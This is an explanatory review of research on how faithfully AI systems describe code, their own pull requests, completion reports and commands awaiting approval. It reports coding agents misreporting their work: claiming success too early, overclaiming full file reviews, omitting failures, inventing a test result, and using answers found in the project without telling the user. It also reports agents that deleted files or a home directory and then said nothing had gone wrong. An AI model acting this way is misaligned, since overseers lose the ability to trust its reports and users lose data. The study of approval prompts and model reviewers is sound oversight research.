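In the example, w is about 2.4. The paper prints this fraction upside down, but that doesn't affect its results, because the researchers chose w by experiment.

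They got the best results when w was above 10, which means that a single failure should outweigh many passes. This reveals a weakness in the formula, which assumes that every test of an inaccurate comment has the same chance of passing, independently of the others. But a comment with one false statement may also make several true ones. Tests of the true statements will mostly pass, and those passes are little evidence about the false one. In the example, the one failed test might be the only one that checks the false statement, and the formula would still give 89%.

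### How well the tests work

Document testing reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3's comments, better than any of the nine earlier checks, and 0.63 on StarCoder's. Both figures cover only errors about the code's behavior, not wrong claims about the programmer's intent or references to things that don't exist, which tests of behavior are not designed to catch.

With one possible cutoff, the method removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If 20 of 100 comments were inaccurate, about 11 inaccurate and 58 accurate comments would remain, so the share of inaccurate comments would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

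| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Share inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After filtering | 58 | 11 | 16% |

The filter discards about 22 accurate comments to remove 9 inaccurate ones, and roughly one in six of the remaining comments is inaccurate.

Some accurate comments failed because of the test environment. Nearly every test of one comment failed because one of them tried to read a file that didn't exist. Another comment said only that a method was no longer supported and might be removed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote both the comments and the tests, added the false claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test failed because the method still worked. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

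CASCADE, a system by Kiecker and colleagues, adds a check on the tests. If a test fails on the real code, a model writes a new version of the method from its documentation alone, and CASCADE runs the tests again. It reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse. A faulty test will usually fail on both versions. For `startsWithAny`, a test that expects "HELLO world!" to match "hello" fails on the real method but passes on a version written from the documentation.

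The researchers tested CASCADE on 71 mistakes that programmers had later corrected in their own documentation, so the errors were real. The table compares its results with those from questioning GPT-4.1-mini directly, the same model that CASCADE used.

| Method | Recall | Precision when 50% are inconsistent | Precision when 10% are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the two are consistent | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
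| Asking whether there is an inconsistency | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Tests alone | 0.59 | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Tests checked against new code | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

The extra check removes most false alarms but also most correct ones. CASCADE misses nearly four in five inconsistencies, often because the tests don't compile or don't cover the mistake. This can be a sensible tradeoff for a project that wants a short list of problems to fix, but it is a poor one for a reader who assumes a description is true because CASCADE didn't flag it.

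An early version of CASCADE had similar precision on real projects. In the nine projects for which the researchers give counts, it flagged 74 of 7,756 functions, and 30 of the flags were correct. The researchers reported 13 of the more serious problems to the projects, and programmers have since fixed 10. Some of the mistakes were in the code, not the documentation. For example, one function was supposed to generate random whole numbers in any range, but it crashed when the lower limit was very large.

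### Why tests suit functions better than commands

Most of the methods in these studies return a value or raise an error, so a program can call them hundreds of times and compare the results without changing anything outside the test. Destructive commands are harder to test because the test has to let them do damage. To check whether `backup.sh` deletes files, the tester has to run it on a disposable copy of the folders. Network requests and payments are harder still, because the tester has to build a simulated service to receive them.

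The starting conditions also matter more. To reveal the deletion in `backup.sh`, a test has to put an extra file in the destination. If the description never mentions deletion, nothing in it would prompt a model working from it to write such a test. The model's tests would check that the script copies new files, replaces changed ones and preserves their permissions, and they would all pass. With the invented probabilities above, six passes would raise the odds that the description contains nothing false to 22 to 1, or 96%. The description does contain nothing false, but a reader could easily take 96% to mean that the command is safe.

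Tests sometimes expose an omission by accident. The documentation of `set_value`, a function in a finance library, says that it sets a value but not what it returns. CASCADE's tests checked that it returns the new value, as such functions usually do, and they failed because it returns the difference between the new value and the old one. Similarly, a model might write a test to check that a backup script leaves other files alone. But the model has to include a test for the right assumption, and it is likely to overlook an unusual side effect.

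Tests also take time to write and run. That time can be worthwhile for a function that many programs will call for years, but a command may run only once, and someone may be waiting to approve it. Some commands have a quicker built-in check. For example, running rsync with `--dry-run` and `--verbose` lists the files it would copy and delete, and a reader can compare that list with the description.

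## What coding agents say about their own changes

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and reads the results, often for many steps without supervision. It then describes its own work to someone who may not have watched. Unlike the models in most summary studies, the agent has the original request, every edit it made and the output of every test it ran, so its descriptions should be easier to get right.

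On sites such as GitHub, this description is often part of a pull request, a proposal to change a project. The pull request also has a title and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A maintainer of the project reads it and either merges the changes or closes it. If an agent adds `--delete` to the rsync command in `backup.sh`, a faithful description would mention that the script now removes files from the backup that are no longer in `notes/`. If the agent writes only "Tidy up the backup script", the maintainer has to find `--delete` in the diff.

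### Pull requests by five agents

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examines 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, taken from the public AIDev collection. That collection covers December 2024 to August 2025, according to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which also uses it. The agents therefore used models that are now old.

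The researchers scored each pull request automatically on three things:

- **Scope:** whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- **File types:** whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- **Task type:** whether the wording suits the task's label, such as bug fix or new feature.

The total runs from 0 to 1:

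score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

A pull request with a score below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent. To set this threshold, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with a kappa of 0.89, and chose the value that gave the best F1 against those labels.

Because of the weights, a description that scores 0 on file types fails even with full marks for the other two parts. Its total would be 0.60, just under the threshold. This could happen when an agent describes new tests but changed no test file. A description that scores 0 only on scope or only on task type could still pass with 0.70.

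| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Inconsistent ones accepted | Others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

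The researchers read all the flagged pull requests as well as the 600, and sorted the 432 that were partially aligned or misaligned into eight types of problem. In 45.4% of these, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope by omitting significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Copilot's descriptions listed changes it had not made in 74.0% of its cases, whereas Cursor's main problem was understated scope (52.8%).

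### What the 1.7% leaves out

The score missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions in the sample of 600. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, which is consistent with it correctly flagging 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions and wrongly flagging 8 others.

These figures allow two rough estimates of the true misalignment rate. About 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests should be truly misaligned (406 × 0.742). If those are 54.8% of all misaligned pull requests, the total is about 550, or 2.4% of the full collection. But the researchers chose the 600 pull requests in the sample to cover the whole range of scores, so low scores were more common in the sample than in the full collection. Of the 569 that passed in the sample, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. At that rate, about 760 of the 22,841 that passed in the full collection would be misaligned, and the overall rate would be 4.6%.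 That is probably too high, because the descriptions that passed in the sample also had lower scores than usual. The true rate is probably between the two estimates.

Like the researchers' 1.7% figure, both estimates still treat partially aligned descriptions as aligned. A description with one false sentence among several true ones could therefore count as aligned. At least 58 of the 600 descriptions were partially aligned or misaligned, but only 42 counted as errors.

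The score also misses false statements about behavior if the description has the right length and gives the right files and type of task. If the agent added `--delete` and wrote "Fix the backup script so that it keeps extra files", the pull request could score close to 1.

Differences between the agents with the lowest rates mean little. Claude Code had only two flagged pull requests, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.3%. Copilot's higher rate is much better established, but people may have given it different kinds of work than the other agents.

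### A study that found high similarity

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined the same collection and reached the more favorable conclusion that agents' descriptions match their changes at least as well as people's do. The researchers compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They converted each description and diff into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that related texts get similar lists, and measured how similar the two were. With the CodeBERT model, agents' pull requests averaged 0.94 and people's 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. With GraphCodeBERT, a related model that takes account of how data moves through code, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78.

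The two studies can both be right about what they measured. Embedding similarity mostly measures whether two texts concern the same subject. "Deletes extra files from the backup" and "keeps extra files in the backup" do, so both would probably score well against a diff that adds `--delete`. Even the lowest-scoring agent pull request reached 0.72 with CodeBERT. Ogenrwot and Businge did not pair descriptions with the wrong diffs, so their results do not show how low a completely mismatched description would score.

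Rare failures are also hard to detect from an average. If 2% of descriptions scored 0.3 lower than the rest, they would reduce the average by only 0.006.

The choice of pull requests also matters. Ogenrwot and Businge studied only merged ones, but projects rejected 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out pull requests with no diff, which would exclude any case where an agent described changes but submitted none.

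Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model as a detector of misaligned descriptions. It flagged about 400 of the 600 descriptions in the sample, including 33 of the 42 misaligned ones. Its precision was 8%, barely above the 7% expected from flagging at random, and its F1 was 0.15. The model was not one of the two that Ogenrwot and Businge used, but Kang and colleagues also found that CodeBERT similarity did not separate accurate comments from inaccurate ones. High similarity is good evidence that an agent's description is on topic, but not that it is true.

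### What reviewers were rejecting

Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests and had only 8 of them accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are 62.2% and 82.5%, and the gap shrinks from about 52 points to about 20. The overall gap therefore does not by itself show that maintainers noticed the false descriptions and lost trust in the agents. For Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, the difference was not statistically significant, though all three had few inconsistent pull requests.

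Many of Copilot's inconsistent pull requests may have been unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" or "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer would close an empty pull request even if its description were well written.

Inconsistent pull requests were still accepted less often after the researchers controlled for the amount of code changed, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. But the researchers did not measure whether the code worked. An agent that misunderstands a task may produce both bad code and a bad description of it, and the maintainer may reject the code without paying much attention to the description.

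Reviewers' comments do not answer the question either. Inconsistent pull requests received an average of 0.37 comments, compared with 0.64 for the others, so most maintainers apparently closed them without explaining why.

The inconsistent pull requests that projects merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for other merged pull requests. A few very slow cases may account for much of this difference. The breakdown by agent omits three of the 115 merged inconsistent pull requests, and the other 112 average about 34 hours.

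Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing maintainers the same code change with either an accurate or an inaccurate description, assigned at random. Any difference in acceptance would then come from the description. Researchers could also measure how often maintainers accept a false description without noticing, which cannot be measured from repository records.

### Reports that the work is finished

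An agent usually ends a task by writing a report on what it changed, which tests it ran and whether the work is complete. A reader can check these claims about actions and results against the session log. Claims about why the model did something concern self-explanation faithfulness instead.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions for cases in which a developer corrected or complained about an agent. In 22.6% of the 16,118 cases it found, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became less common. The growth was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line agents were analyzed separately, so some of it may reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting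 made up a larger share of the problems.

Developers complain only about errors they notice. To estimate how common errors are in all reports, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real sessions and checked the claims in them against the logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond the evidence, but they did not fault an agent merely for running no tests.

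Individual claims were more reliable than that figure suggests. Based on the scores Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector, about 484 of 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful. As in summaries of Java methods, the errors clustered, here in a minority of reports. Reports averaged nearly six claims, so independent errors would have affected about 73% of reports, twice the observed share.

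Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The agents had often done real work and run real checks:

- One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.
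- Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on had tested the previous version, which was still running.
- A third ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the line stating that the tool had checked 236 files. It reported "All clean", although that line can also appear when the tool finds errors.

A reader who saw only the passing tests or the health check would probably have believed these reports. To find the errors, someone had to compare what each check tested with what the report described.

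Users needed a median of three more messages to correct a report. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Because these cases start with a complaint, they do not show how users respond to false reports in general. Some of the dissatisfaction was probably with the software, which often still did not work.

The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the 37.2% may not hold for private projects. One researcher labeled the reports and another checked the labels, but the study does not report how often two people labeling independently would agree.

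### False claims, silence and admissions

Researchers can measure the same behavior in controlled tests, where they know exactly what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's input limit. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare each report with the list of files read.

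The table shows the share of runs with each outcome, for four of the twelve models and for all of them together.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
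| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Grok-4.6 made false claims least often of the twelve models, but its reports were misleading in 62% of runs when unmentioned gaps are also counted, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that read from every file. Reading less presumably caused the misses, but the false claim gave the user no reason to look for the missed defects.

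The agents in these tasks reviewed files rather than changing them, and their omissions may be less common in shorter jobs. Still, the models are recent, and the test neither pressured them to mislead nor made the task impossible.

Coding agents' reports seem more trustworthy when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

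The reported rate of false success claims also depends on whether a study counts them among all tasks or only among failed ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The figure covers only agents designed to announce when they have finished. At that rate, such an agent that failed on 20% of tasks would falsely claim success on about 15% of all tasks.

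Reports can also be hard to classify. In a comparison of four coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) initially flagged 15 claims of completion as false and confirmed 13. In one confirmed case, OpenAI's Codex first said it had implemented both functions, then explained that its own tests failed because a package was missing. The opening is misleading, but a careful reader would learn that something was wrong.

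### What the developers of the models report

AI companies now test for false reports before they release a model and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviors found in coding work.

In a test described in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a status report or a pull-request description. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it left out the failures.

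Earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 did so much less often. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviews the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose sessions in which another model had already misled the user, so the high rates do not apply to ordinary work. The improvement is large, but the sessions were shorter than those in which Anthropic had seen similar failures in practice, and Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 misled readers in 40% of their much longer file reviews.

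The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the measured rate of misreporting depends on what counts as misreporting. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for training sessions in which the final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so these rates are minimums.

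In another test from the same card, the answer to a coding task was already in the project, for example in an earlier fix that someone had undone. Mythos 5.1 used such answers without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The first test would not necessarily flag this, because a report can leave out where a solution came from without contradicting the log.

The card also describes a clearly made-up test result. An early version of Mythos 5.1 produced two strategies for a computer game and wrote that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had no tool for running code.

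### Checking a report against the log

With a log, readers can check a report claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and instructions based on the errors they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

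In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. The detector flagged this mismatch, which the simpler request failed to identify. The detector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The researchers acknowledge that their labels and the detector could share errors, so the detector's scores may be somewhat too high.

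### Comparison with summaries of other people's code

The 1.7% rate for pull requests is far below the rates from expert comparison, which found faults in 14% to 22% of commit messages and 32% of Java summaries. But the experts looked for individual false statements, whereas the pull-request score compares length, file types and wording, so the gap does not show that agents describe their own changes more faithfully. When Yang and colleagues checked agents' reports claim by claim, they found errors in 37% of them.

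That figure is not directly comparable with the 32% either. A summary of a Java method describes what the code does, and one wrong detail makes it faulty. A closing report also makes claims about tests, deployments and whether the task is finished. Those claims may be easier to get right because the agent has access to the results, or harder because they often depend on conditions it never tested. Training may also favor claims of success. Tang and colleagues suggest that current methods reward working code and completed tasks more than honest reporting, though they did not test this.

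The models also differ, as does how the material was selected. The experts labeled output from models released in 2024 or earlier, on code that the researchers selected. The pull requests and reports come from work that people chose to give to agents, and exclude whatever those people discarded or kept private.

It is unclear whether a model describes its own code changes more faithfully than someone else's, because no published study appears to have made a fair comparison. Such a study would have the same model describe the same changes twice, once in the session where it made them and once in a new session that shows only the code. Experts would then label both descriptions without knowing which was which.

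## Descriptions of commands that wait for approval

An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no before the agent runs it. The user can still stop the agent at this point, whereas a closing report arrives after the files have changed. Many prompts also include a line describing the command, and a user who can't easily read shell commands may decide based on that line alone.

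### What the prompt shows and who writes it

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical approval prompt. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). It contains a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command, `npm test`, and a notice that approval is needed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands that start with `npm test`, switch to a mode with fewer prompts, or refuse.

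The line about approval is generic, so fixed code probably produces it. The description is specific to the command, so it most likely comes from the model that chose the command, although the documentation doesn't specify its source.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, uses both kinds of text. When its model asks to run a command outside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network, it also writes a justification. For network requests, Codex can use a fixed label followed by the name of the site. A justification gives the reason for a command but may include little about its effects. For example, "I need to free up disk space" could be a true justification for a command that deletes the wrong folder.

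Fixed text can be even less informative. Rao (2026) describes a fault in which Codex's app and editor extension did not receive the command with the approval request. They had to reconstruct it from a proposed permission rule, and the prompt could appear with no content. In a sample request, the only reason given was that a command "requires approval by policy", which explains why the prompt appeared but not what will happen if the user approves.

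Other products show only the command. Seqera's *Command approval* gives an example in which the assistant requests approval to run `rm -rf ./build/`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The user can approve, reject or edit the command. Showing only the command avoids the risk of a false description, but it doesn't help users who don't know what `rm -rf` does.

A separate model call could write the description instead. Claude Code has a somewhat similar feature, though it is off by default and isn't part of the approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *interactive mode* page, the same model occasionally rereads the conversation in a second request and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the agent didn't point out. The model can't open files or run commands during this second request.

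### Measured accuracy on shell commands

No published study appears to give a hand-checked error rate for current models' descriptions of single shell commands. The closest evidence concerns longer scripts and models from early 2025. For *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals with more than five years of Bash experience rate generated comments from 1 to 4. The table shows how many comments on 100 multi-line scripts received one of the two lowest marks.

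| Model | Low marks for correctness | Low marks for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 31 |
| Bash-Commenter | 27 | 29 |

Bash-Commenter is a small model that the researchers trained on Bash scripts. With 100 scripts, its lead over the two general models could easily be due to chance. A low mark also doesn't necessarily mean the comment contained a false statement, since raters may have marked it down for being vague or incomplete.

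Commands that wait for approval are usually shorter. The experts also rated Bash-Commenter's comments on 200 single-line commands and gave 41 of them (20.5%) low marks for correctness. They did not rate comments by GPT-4.1 or Claude on these commands, so those models have only word-overlap scores. GPT-4.1 scored far below simple methods that reuse the comment from a similar command, probably because it wrote more than the human-written references, which were only about a dozen words long.

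Two experts then sorted 100 of Bash-Commenter's faulty comments by their main error. Among the comments on single commands, 38% left out what an option does, 16% left out other important logic, and only 8% described something the command doesn't do. These shares are rough because, according to the paper, all 100 comments had low correctness marks in the human evaluation, but the published ratings contain only 68 such comments.

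A description can omit an option that keeps a command from being dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1's comment did not mention `-print0` and `xargs -0`, so it would fit the command with or without them. These options keep a filename with spaces in one piece when one program passes a list of files to another. Without these options in the command, `old notes` can be split into `old` and `notes`, and a command that deletes the listed files may then delete two other files.

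An older study comes closer to giving a miss rate. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RACONTEUR*, built a system that explains shell commands to security analysts. To test the explanations, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo read them and classify each command as malicious or harmless. It recognized 59.8% of the malicious commands from GPT-4's explanations and 79.2% from RACONTEUR's. The precision and accuracy figures for GPT-4's explanations imply that about half the commands were malicious and that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless ones.

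About 40% of malicious commands went unrecognized after a then-leading model explained them. The classifier must have caused some of these failures, because a weak model can misjudge a good explanation. Current models would probably do better at both explaining and classifying. Attack commands also differ from an agent's honest mistakes, since an attacker has a reason to make commands hard to read.

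### What carries over from function summaries

Descriptions in approval prompts are short, so they contain fewer claims that can be false than long summaries do. "Run the test suite" contains only one claim. But short descriptions also have less room to mention side effects, so omissions may make up a larger share of their errors.

Models probably also follow names when they describe commands. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings file lists under the name "test". This is usually a set of tests, but it could also erase and rebuild a local database. The description "Run the test suite" would then be incomplete, and nothing in the command would reveal the problem. A model can give a better description if it has opened the settings file; otherwise it has to rely on the name.

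Programs such as rsync have public manuals and appear in many tutorials, so a model is more likely to describe `--delete` correctly than an unfamiliar Java class. The error rate for descriptions of common commands could therefore be well below the 32% for summaries of Java methods.

However, the effects of a command depend heavily on details that are easy to overlook or that lie outside the command. Anthropic's documentation gives several examples in which Claude Code asks for approval of commands that might look harmless:

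- `ps aux` lists running programs. `ps auxe` also prints their environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.
- Before `find` starts, the shell replaces an unquoted wildcard such as `*` with the names of matching files. If one of those names is `-delete`, `find` may treat it as an instruction to delete.
- `git` can run small programs, called hooks, that are stored in a project's folder. Moving to another folder before running `git` can therefore run code that the command doesn't mention.

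In the second and third examples, the same command can be harmless in one folder and harmful in another, so a description based only on the command would be right in only one of them. The same is true of `backup.sh`, which deletes nothing if the destination holds no extra files. Most studies of function summaries give the model a piece of code and ask what it does, so they don't test whether the model has checked the files on a particular machine.

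An approval can also cover more than the command whose description the user read. If the user chooses not to be asked again about `npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule that covers later commands starting with those words, including in future sessions on the same project. If someone later changes what `npm test` runs, Claude Code can run the new version without showing a prompt.

### When the command and the description share a mistake

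The model that writes a command has an advantage over an outside summarizer, because it can draw on the user's request and the goal behind the command. A description that states this goal is useful when the agent has chosen the wrong one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. In 76 of them, the model pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive. If such an agent describes its command as "Delete the old logs", the user can see that this isn't what they asked for.

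The same advantage becomes a weakness when the model chooses the wrong command for the right goal. In 27 of the reports, the model understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, an unescaped `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In another case, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

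A model that didn't notice the problem with `~` would probably have described its command as "Delete the stray file named ~". This description matches the user's request and the model's intention but misdescribes the command, so comparing the description with the request would only reassure the user.

Suppose that 10 in 1,000 commands contain a mistake of this kind, and that the acting model repeats the mistake in 9 of the 10 descriptions. If a separate model that sees only the command and the relevant files writes the descriptions instead, and misreads 2 of the 10 commands, the number of mistakes with a matching false description falls from 9 to 2.

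The benefit depends on the second model making different mistakes. Another call to the same model may misinterpret `~` in the same way, especially if its input includes the conversation in which the first call explained the command's intended effect. A model that isn't given the conversation avoids that influence but cannot determine whether the user wants the deletion. A product could show both descriptions, since almost anyone would notice the conflict between "Delete a stray file" and "Deletes your home directory".

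Agents often fail to notice such mistakes even after the command has run. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These are cases that people found serious enough to report, so they do not show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

### Why good self-explanations are not enough

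Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict how it will answer similar questions. These explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, which is a reason to ask the acting model why it chose a command.

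Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight or swerve. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when equal numbers of people were at risk. When the researchers swapped the men and women in the scenario, it chose to swerve.

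Even a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a model describes commands accurately. The questions were about things like whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a company, and the observer had to predict the model's answer, correct or not.

Suppose an agent explains, "I used `--delete` so that the two folders would match". If the explanation is faithful, it helps the user predict that the agent will use `--delete` the next time someone asks for matching folders. But the user can't learn from it that the destination contains a folder of photographs that the command would delete.

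### Two calculations with invented numbers

A low error rate can still produce frequent errors over a day's work. Suppose 2% of descriptions are false and a user reads 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false description is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The expected number of false descriptions is one. If the 50 approvals were 25 commands that each ran twice with the same description, the chance of at least one would fall to 40% (1 − 0.98^25), but any false description would appear twice. Most false descriptions would be harmless, since most commands are. For example, it rarely matters if a description gives the wrong reason for listing the files in a folder.

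To estimate the risk of harm, suppose that 0.5% of commands are harmful and that the user rejects every command whose description discloses the harm. If descriptions miss 30% of the harms, the risk that remains is

0.5% × 30% = 0.15%

At a miss rate of 90%, the risk is 0.45%, only slightly below the 0.5% risk of approving everything unread. Over 1,000 approvals, that means an average of 4.5 harmful commands rather than 1.5.

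Average accuracy can hide this difference. The table compares two imaginary models that each describe 10,000 commands, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False descriptions of harmless commands | 199 (2%) | About 100 (1%) |
| Harmful commands with the harm omitted or misstated | 15 (30%) | 45 (90%) |
| Overall accuracy | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk after a reassuring description | 0.15% | 0.45% |

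Model B is more accurate overall but leaves three times as much risk as Model A. It would rank first on a benchmark of ordinary commands, because harmful commands are too rare to affect the average much. The 0.5% is a guess, and the true share surely varies with the task and the agent. If it were 0.05%, both risks would be ten times smaller, but Model B's would still be three times Model A's.

### Whether readers notice

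These calculations assume that the user believes the description, but some users will also read the command and notice a problem. How often they would notice a false description is important but unknown, and the available studies of readers mostly address other questions.

Deng and colleagues had 52 computer science students rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations of shell commands helped them understand each command and decide whether it was malicious. In a separate part, the students rated each explanation's correctness against a reference answer. The students preferred detailed, clearly formatted explanations and explicit warnings. These ratings don't show how often the explanations would have misled the students at an approval prompt, because users there have no reference answer and a false explanation can also be detailed and well formatted.

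Thorough checking takes far too long for routine approvals. The Java experts who worked with Maharaj and colleagues needed 30 minutes or more per summary. Each summary described about 23 code elements, so they spent roughly 80 seconds on each element. Approval texts are much shorter, but at that rate a text that describes three elements might take four minutes to check, and 50 of them would take more than three hours. Checking for omissions, which the experts did not do, would take additional time.

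Users are likely to spend a few seconds instead, and an accurate description does not help those who have stopped reading. Zhong and colleagues write that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which users approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off.

An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would ask people to approve or reject a series of commands, a few of them harmful, and randomly assign each person to see the commands alone, with true descriptions, or with false ones. Comparing the share of harmful commands that each group approves would show how much false descriptions mislead people and how much true ones help.

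In some products the reader is now another model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode of Claude Code in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex and calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the limits on what the agent may do without approval stay the same. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an arrangement in the code editor VS Code where the user has to confirm only the actions that a model judge does not approve. Microsoft warns that the judge can make mistakes.

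In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that 15 models acting as approvers caught 98% of harmful requests when shown text derived from the call itself, but only 30% when shown the agent's own account of the call.

### Showing the description or the command first

The main arguments for descriptions are that they save time and help people who don't know the command line. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the Cursor code editor asks for an explanation next to each command, with risky patterns such as recursive deletion highlighted. The user wants to check that a command does what they expect, learn unfamiliar tools and stop "approving opaque one-liners". Users can already ask for an explanation in the chat, but it is easy to forget to do so when the choice on screen is between running and skipping.

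The argument for putting the command first is that it determines what will run, whereas the description can be wrong. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises users to check that the command has no unexpected options and that its file paths, including the targets of symbolic links (shortcuts to other locations), lead where they should. A description such as "Back up the notes" omits the options, paths and link targets.

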